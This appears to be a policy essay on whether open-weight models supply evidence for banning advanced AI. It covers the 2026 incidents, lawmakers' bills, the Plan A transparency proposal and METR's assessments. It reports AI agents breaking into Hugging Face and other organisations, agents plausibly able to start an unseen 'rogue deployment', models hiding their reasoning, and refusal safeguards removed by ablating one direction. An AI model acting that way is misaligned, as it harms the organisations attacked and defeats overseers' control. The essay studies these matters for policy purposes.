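Suppose investigators can trace to AI 40 per cent of attacks that use hosted models, but only 10 per cent of those that use downloaded open models. Open models would then have to cause four times as many attacks as hosted ones to produce the same number of clear warnings. Anyone who supports open release for the sake of evidence has to weigh that evidence against the extra harm.

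The July attack on Hugging Face shows how useful a developer's records can be. When Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the ban bill, it quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". Investigators could read these messages because the agents ran on OpenAI's systems. If criminals had run similar agents on their own machines, Hugging Face might have seen only the break-in.

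Politicians can still blame AI without knowing which model an attacker used. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders cited the British prime minister's statement that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Such claims may increase support for regulation in general, but lawmakers can learn little from them about whether to restrict published weights, closed models or the research behind both.

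### Two open letters in one week

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. By early September, Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents accessed four other public services, and that a badly configured test gave Meta's model internet access.

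The White House was worried about Chinese open models at the same time. Within days of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese labs that publish their models' weights (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter coordinated by Microsoft that urged policymakers not to restrict open models. By 2 August it had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI signed after publication, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, did too.

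The signatories argued that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well.

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a response calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He did not ask for a blanket ban, but he wanted safety tests that would prevent any developer from releasing a sufficiently capable model until the developer had reduced the risks. For a very capable model, this could amount to a ban on publishing the weights, since users can remove safeguards once they have them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to sign, since the signatories defended distillation and Amodei wanted a crackdown on it.

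The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. Employees of AI companies signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

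Some companies, including OpenAI, were represented among the signatories of both letters. OpenAI signed the letter in defense of open weights, and its chief scientist signed the one about pacing AI development. Supporting open release is therefore compatible with wanting the means to slow development, though neither letter included a call for a ban on research.

### From the letters to the ban bill

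In August Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they pause development. According to Common Dreams, he warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

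They introduced the bill on 23 September with support from several current employees of AI companies. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). By backing a ban, these employees went much further than the July letter, which had asked only for tools.

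The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is not legally enforceable, and it does not pause research or ban any kind of AI.

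Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in a speech on 2 December, but only the president can formally declare one. His bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). He plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

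The new majority improves the bill's chances of getting a hearing. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can call witnesses, although the Commerce Committee would probably still handle the bill. Some newly elected Democrats may also support it, including Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, who backs similar proposals, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). But Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

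### Which models the lawmakers cite

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced a bill in July, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their models or cut off customers in an emergency. The table lists the main events that the sponsors of the two bills have cited:

| Event | Sponsors who cite it | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Sanders and Casar; Lieu and Moran | Closed |
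| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Sanders and Casar | Closed |
| Meta's model broke into another company | Sanders and Casar | Under test at the time; the sponsors do not say whether it was open |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had inadequate safeguards | Lieu and Moran | Closed |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's healthcare system | Sanders | Closed |
| Scientists or others used AI to create new viruses | Sanders and Casar | Not stated |
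| AI-assisted cyberattacks on Britain increased in November | Sanders | Not stated |

No event on the list is clearly the work of an open model, though the claim about viruses may be an exception. The sponsors may have been referring to a 2025 experiment in which researchers used Evo, a biology model with public weights, to design viruses that infect bacteria. If so, the evidence came from published research rather than an attack.

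Open models may have done more harm than the list shows, because lawmakers can cite only harm they know about, and harm from downloaded models is harder to trace. Some of the British attacks, for example, may have involved open models. But lawmakers have no reason to restrict a model over harm that hasn't been traced to it.

The Kill Switch Act also shows how an incident can lead to a bill that does not cover open models. According to Mowshowitz, the bill applies only to hosted models, so developers of open models would be exempt from its requirement because they cannot meet it.

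In one case, the success of open models made officials in Washington want more of them rather than restrictions. Mowshowitz relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met several labs to discuss how American open models could catch up with Chinese ones.

### What the polls measure

By the end of 2026 many Americans were worried about AI. Politico found that about two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Gallup found that 70 per cent opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area (both reported in Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Bernie Sanders cited a poll in which 81 per cent said Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*).

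These figures measure opinion at one time, so they can't show whether the summer's incidents changed it. Measuring a change would require asking similar people the same question before and after July. With 1,000 people in each poll, a result near 50 per cent would have to move by about 4.4 points for the change to be statistically significant at the usual level. Even a significant change would not show which event caused it.

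An older survey series suggests that public concern about AI can rise without a disaster. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, a closed system. It was still 50 per cent in 2025, so much of the concern predates the incidents of 2026.

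In November, voters also passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres. These are binding and might slow AI development a little by making new computing capacity harder to build. But Mowshowitz thinks people oppose data centres almost entirely for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, and one commentator he quotes mentions water and farmland. The votes are therefore weak evidence that people want to ban superintelligence, and even weaker evidence that AI incidents persuaded them.

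### What one year can show about cause

The incidents may have led to the ban bill. Sanders and Casar announced it seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and they cited the attack as a reason. The bill would also have a new federal department supervise the removal of capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", according to the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate.

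But Sanders wanted limits on AI well before July. He gave a Senate speech on AI on 25 February (Congressional Record, 2026). A month later he proposed an immediate moratorium on new AI data centres until strong national safeguards were in place (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The incidents may have led him to ask for more, or given him better arguments for limits he already wanted.

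The July employees' letter has a similar history. Nolan notes that in June, before the attack, Anthropic had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. The attack may have helped attract signatures, but the letter's central idea predated it.

NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the July letter's warning in support of his ban. The letter's signatories had warned that development might outrun human control, but they had asked for tools to manage the pace, not a ban. Because Sanders used the letter to support his bill, counting the two as independent responses to the summer's events would exaggerate the evidence.

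The best evidence of an effect comes from people who changed their minds. The Trump administration did so when it ordered federal screening after the Mythos announcement. Other pressures may have contributed, but the administration's change of position is more informative than a new bill from a longstanding critic of the industry.

Nobody can tell from 2026 how Congress would have reacted without open models, because some labs published strong ones throughout the year while others kept theirs closed. The year does show that open release is not necessary for a ban to reach the political agenda. It is unknown whether open release would make a ban more likely to pass, and ten weeks in committee is too short to conclude that the bill has failed.

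### Whether to wait for warning shots

The founder of a group that campaigns for a pause thinks hoping for a small disaster is callous and mistaken. She imagines a misaligned AI killing several thousand intensive-care patients through the machines it controls. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the true cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

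She argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it means, so campaigners should explain the danger beforehand. She gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She already had firm views about what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation, and when ChatGPT did, she left her job in another field to campaign for a pause.

Other sceptics point out that a near miss can make people less careful. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and many people found this funny because the chatbot clearly could not carry out the threats. Microsoft changed the system, and similar behaviour from later models was no longer considered newsworthy.

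*Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a visible disaster would probably come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt. A lab could then argue that the solution was a smarter model or a better defensive one. Scott Alexander expects governments to react strongly to the first harm, but that would not help if they responded by funding more AI.

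The same page cites COVID-19 as a warning that governments largely failed to act on. Scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet by August 2025 governments had done little to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026 the US banned federal funding for such research, which somewhat weakens this precedent, though others may still fund it. A response that takes more than six years would be far too slow for AI if the most worried researchers are right.

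People who favour preparing for warning shots accept most of these objections, but think useful warning shots are more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed. Labs replace models often, so a misaligned model might expect its developer to change its goals and act before it could succeed. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate its chances. These failed attempts would come before a total loss of control and could give governments time to react.

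Since the reaction could be good or bad, these writers want governments and labs to decide in advance which events should trigger which response. *Will there be warning shots?* makes the related point that an event may create the will to act, but people who already have a plan often determine what is done. After the September 11 attacks, the US went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

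Sanders's bill is some evidence that preparation matters. He had been campaigning on AI for more than a year and was able to announce the bill within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. He could also draw on existing proposals for a ban.

Advance commitments have worked less well when the companies that made them decide whether they apply. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level in its safety policy without adequate controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. Such commitments would be more reliable if someone outside the company judged whether an event had triggered them.

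Preparation also carries a risk, because people who expect an incident to help their cause may exaggerate it or do less to prevent it. Supporters of the plan to publish dangerous models to produce evidence would go further and knowingly make such incidents more likely.

Incidents can be useful even if they don't change anyone's politics. Air-crash investigators learn how to prevent the next crash, and AI researchers could learn from small failures in the same way. *Will there be warning shots?* doubts that labs can do this, because they cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to a faulty part as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire. That is too pessimistic for some incidents, since METR could reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents did and what they were trying to achieve. However, this does not mean that anyone can reliably train agents not to behave that way.

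### Who would resist a later ban

The July letter, which had 235 signatories, showed how quickly companies can organise, lending some support to the worry that users of open models would resist a later ban. New releases add to the number of users. According to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model, on 1 December, and Jeff Bezos invited people to build it into their commercial products. Businesses that do so would have to consider how a ban would affect those products.

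The letter is only indirect evidence of this problem, because its signatories were defending open models and a research ban might not affect existing ones. Mowshowitz also dismisses the letter because signing it cost companies nothing. Their willingness to spend money opposing a particular bill would better measure their resistance.

Closed release also creates opponents of a halt to frontier research, since OpenAI and its investors have far more to lose from one than most users of open models. Mowshowitz says that Leading the Future, a lobbying group that fights AI regulation, mainly represents OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open release adds many smaller opponents across more industries and electoral districts, and lawmakers may be more sympathetic to them than to a large lab.

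## Getting the evidence by opening the research instead of the models

A lab could show outsiders how it trains its models without giving anyone the weights. Researchers might then spot a dangerous practice before it harmed anybody, and governments would not have to wait for an attack traceable to AI. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

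### What Plan A would publish

In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but a deal between the US and China delays it until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles behind the deal:

- Buy time by prohibiting the sudden acceleration that could follow if AI systems took over AI research.
- Publish the research from frontier training centres, including methods for alignment.
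- Spread comparable capabilities over several companies and countries.
- Keep progress reversible, by destroying the computing power built under the deal if the deal fails.

Neither country would have to trust the other, because they would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models under a capability limit, which both governments would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause once models were about as capable as the best human minds, and use those models to work on alignment.

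The second principle is total research transparency. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, the public would immediately see nearly all code, algorithms, experiments and training runs. Weights, some training data and a few other details would stay inside the data centre, where even the lab's researchers could not view them directly. Anyone could buy computing time there and experiment on a half-trained model, with the same access as the lab's staff. Ordinary users would reach finished models through separate data centres that send out only the models' answers.

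An upload limit of about one megabyte a second would make weights harder to steal. At this speed, copying them out would take decades, as Alexander claims, only if the model were very large. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and a thief using the whole connection could copy them in 32 days. The plan would also publish a copy of everything that leaves the data centre, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

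Plan A is therefore far more open about methods than today's closed labs, but it would restrict the release of weights more than current law does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, notes that the plan would ban further advanced open-weight models. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without that ban.

### How inspection could lead to a ban

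The critique quotes an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning in 2031. Continual learning would let a model learn new skills while in use. Because the research is public, companies and non-profits worldwide soon notice. They see a danger because regulators rely on studying a model before release, and those studies would mean little if the model kept learning afterwards. Chinese regulators are content, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to ban the practice if the US does too.

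No accident has happened at this point, and the evidence is a published method that anyone can examine. The resulting ban is much narrower than the one MIRI wants, because it stops one practice and lets other research continue.

However, governments get this evidence only after they sign the deal. In the scenario, several alarming events on the scale of the Mythos announcement first convince the US government that it has lost control of the situation. Inspection could provide evidence for later bans, but something else has to persuade governments to open the research.

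According to the critique, the deal gives its parties no way to settle disputes except bargaining and threatening to destroy each other's data centres. The author who replied would welcome a better procedure, but thinks that even unstructured bargaining over public evidence would be better than the current situation.

Continual learning is also an unusually clear case. One reader imagines a less clear one in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use and seemingly a little smarter. By the time American officials have contacted Indian ones, other companies have probably copied the method and nothing bad has happened. A month later, a test suggests that models have become more inclined to scheme. In this scenario, the American regulator is small and busy with complaints about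 issues such as bias and persuasion, and the president would have to threaten other countries over one ambiguous score.

This reader doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If methods now become three times as efficient each year, halving the pace would make them about 1.7 times as efficient each year. Under a fixed limit on training compute, effective compute would then grow tenfold in 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

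The planners also expect transparency to slow progress because labs could no longer profit from secret discoveries. Their example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in numbers that people cannot read, rather than in words. A lab might develop it for fear that a rival will do so first, but has less reason to if every rival can see and copy the result. But a lab could still profit from being first, and many researchers like to publish. According to a podcast host in the same discussion, one of the planners conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

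### What METR could not ask

*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in METR researcher Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, supports opening the research. Its author had just run the process behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR studied the companies' most capable internal models and some unpublished information. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing.

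METR had to decide in advance what it wanted to argue, because each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. It could ask whether a company's models used neuralese, and all four companies said theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed a problem nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

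Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group inside METR could see everything, because the companies could still redact what they had shared. One METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences from inside and could not tell even a manager how it was going. Once METR could talk to more people, they raised many considerations it had missed.

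METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is reassuring about the answers METR received, but it doesn't cover questions METR could not ask.

Open research would make rules easier to write because outsiders could investigate before deciding which facts mattered. It would also make rules easier to enforce. Many companies say they avoid putting "too much training pressure" on a model's chain of thought, since that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Several have admitted doing some of this training by accident. A regulator would struggle to define "too much" for every case, but if the training records were public, rival researchers could point out a violation as it happened. They could also look for secret loyalties that a company might have trained into a model to serve the company's interests.

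But publicity could discourage some useful research. In the transparency plan, the planners admit that a company might avoid studying its own models' misbehaviour if it had to publish embarrassing results. One of them adds in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that companies would have little commercial reason to pay for safety research that rivals could copy for free, and suggests large public subsidies.

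### The price in secrets

The Planned Obsolescence essay concedes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets. The US would also lose much of its lead over China, partly because the methods would be published and partly because Plan A would regulate how much computing power each side has. The author expects that the world will probably have to settle for a weaker arrangement based on outside auditors.

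The planners compared four levels of openness. The table's leak figures come from the transparency plan, which calls them very rough. The figures for safety information are one planner's guesses in *Five counterintuitive insights*.

| Option | What outsiders get | Algorithmic progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and experiments | 67% | 90% |
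| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from auditors inside the site | 47% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, and researchers cannot leave the site | 14% | 0% |
| Ban on large-scale research | Not applicable | None, because there is nothing new to leak | Not estimated |

On these figures, moving from filtered to total transparency would raise the share of algorithms leaked by 20 percentage points and the share of safety information outsiders receive by 50 points. Filtered transparency adds little secrecy because researchers would remember what they had seen and could tell others when they left. Still, a small share of the algorithms could be crucial, so the percentages may understate the importance of a leak.

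### Publishing algorithms while limiting chips

Plan A conflicts most sharply with MIRI over publishing research. MIRI wants to ban the publication of better algorithms because each one weakens a limit on computing power, while Plan A would make them available to everyone. Published algorithms, like published weights, also cannot be recalled.

The planners have two main defences against leaked algorithms. First, regulators would steer companies towards improving models by using more computing power, so there would be fewer new algorithms to leak. They would also favour improvements that are useless without huge datasets or many chips. Second, anyone who copied an algorithm would need chips to use it, and inspectors would know where almost all the chips were. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

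Ordinary computers are poorly suited to training frontier models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. But if published methods became ten times as efficient, 0.5 to 1 per cent might be enough, which is the kind of gain MIRI worries about.

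Hidden chips are a more immediate problem. The planners' median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. Under Plan A, the world's stock of chips would grow very quickly. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a 2032 cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the US alone, and 0.5 per cent of that would be 25 million. About 29,000 H100-equivalents could train a model like GPT-6 Astra in 100 days. New chips should be harder to divert than existing ones, but inspectors would have to become more accurate as the stock grew. In *Five counterintuitive insights*, the planner estimates a roughly 20 per cent risk that a secret project overtakes the deal's members or comes close enough to force them to act.

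People could also apply the published methods to open-weight models that are already public, as one commenter on the announcement points out.

Restricting new algorithms to the US and Chinese governments would not fully solve the problem. Another commenter notes that these governments are the ones best able to hide a large project, so each could secretly use a breakthrough that both knew about. Secrecy would mainly keep the breakthrough from smaller groups. That could still be valuable if the new method worked on modest hardware, which is the case MIRI fears most.

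### If the deal collapses

The planners estimate about a 50 per cent chance that a slowdown deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, or about 6.7 per cent a year at a constant rate.

According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, computing power would have grown about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly build better AI, and the planners think each tenfold increase in computing power makes this about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The parties would also have a public collection of algorithms they had judged too dangerous to use, and a cheat could start using them at once.

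Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy. America's new data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China's would be in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working without regular approval from the other. If the deal failed, both countries would be left with smaller stocks of chips, in proportion to what they had before the deal.

Forethought doubts that the US and China would go through with this. If the US cheated and pulled ahead, China could respond by destroying American data centres, but it would lose its own too. The damage would be enormous if most of the economy ran on AI. The US might also have already copied its new weights elsewhere, and if China hesitated for even a few days, it could be too late.

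Even if the chips were successfully destroyed, everyone would still know the published algorithms, so a new race would start with better methods and a smaller American lead. Publication is therefore reasonably safe while the deal limits chips, but much less safe after the deal ends. Forethought would instead start by pausing the growth of computing power and improving software slowly, but this would leak more useful progress to secret projects.

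The planner still thinks the gamble is worthwhile, estimating a 95 per cent chance of a "great future" under a well-executed ten-year Plan A and a 20 per cent chance with no slowdown. If half the attempts at Plan A collapsed and every collapse ended in disaster, the chance would still be 47.5 per cent. That figure depends almost entirely on the 95 per cent guess, which assumes that governments would use the time very well.

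### Evidence that needs no treaty

Embedded evaluators are the closest substitute, because they can follow a lab's work without publishing its secrets. METR has had a researcher work inside Anthropic. It also used unpublished material to review what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated AI research, and later updated that review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but the companies supply the access and computing it needs. A company that disliked the findings could end the arrangement unless the law required it to give evaluators access, as Amodei has proposed.

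Whistleblowers can reveal things that an evaluator never thought to ask about, but they take a personal risk. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped those terms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects staff who manage serious safety risks from retaliation by developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a suitable person in the company. The law may not cover an engineer in another team, and it doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. An employee may also see only part of a project and misjudge it, so somebody still has to be able to check the claim.

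Safety studies on open-weight models are the easiest source of evidence, since researchers need nobody's permission. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found one pattern that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The experiment needed access to the models' internals, and its results help explain why people can remove safeguards from published weights so easily.

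A second study bears more directly on loss of control. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained small open models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Other researchers had first found the effect mainly in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, using the company's fine-tuning service, but with open models outsiders could examine what had changed inside.

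Neither study required anyone to publish a dangerous model. Both are good evidence that developers do not fully understand what training does, and a regulator could cite them to justify tests or limits on particular methods. They are much weaker evidence about whether a frontier model would resist human control, because small models lack the abilities that would make resistance dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on the labs' strongest internal models.
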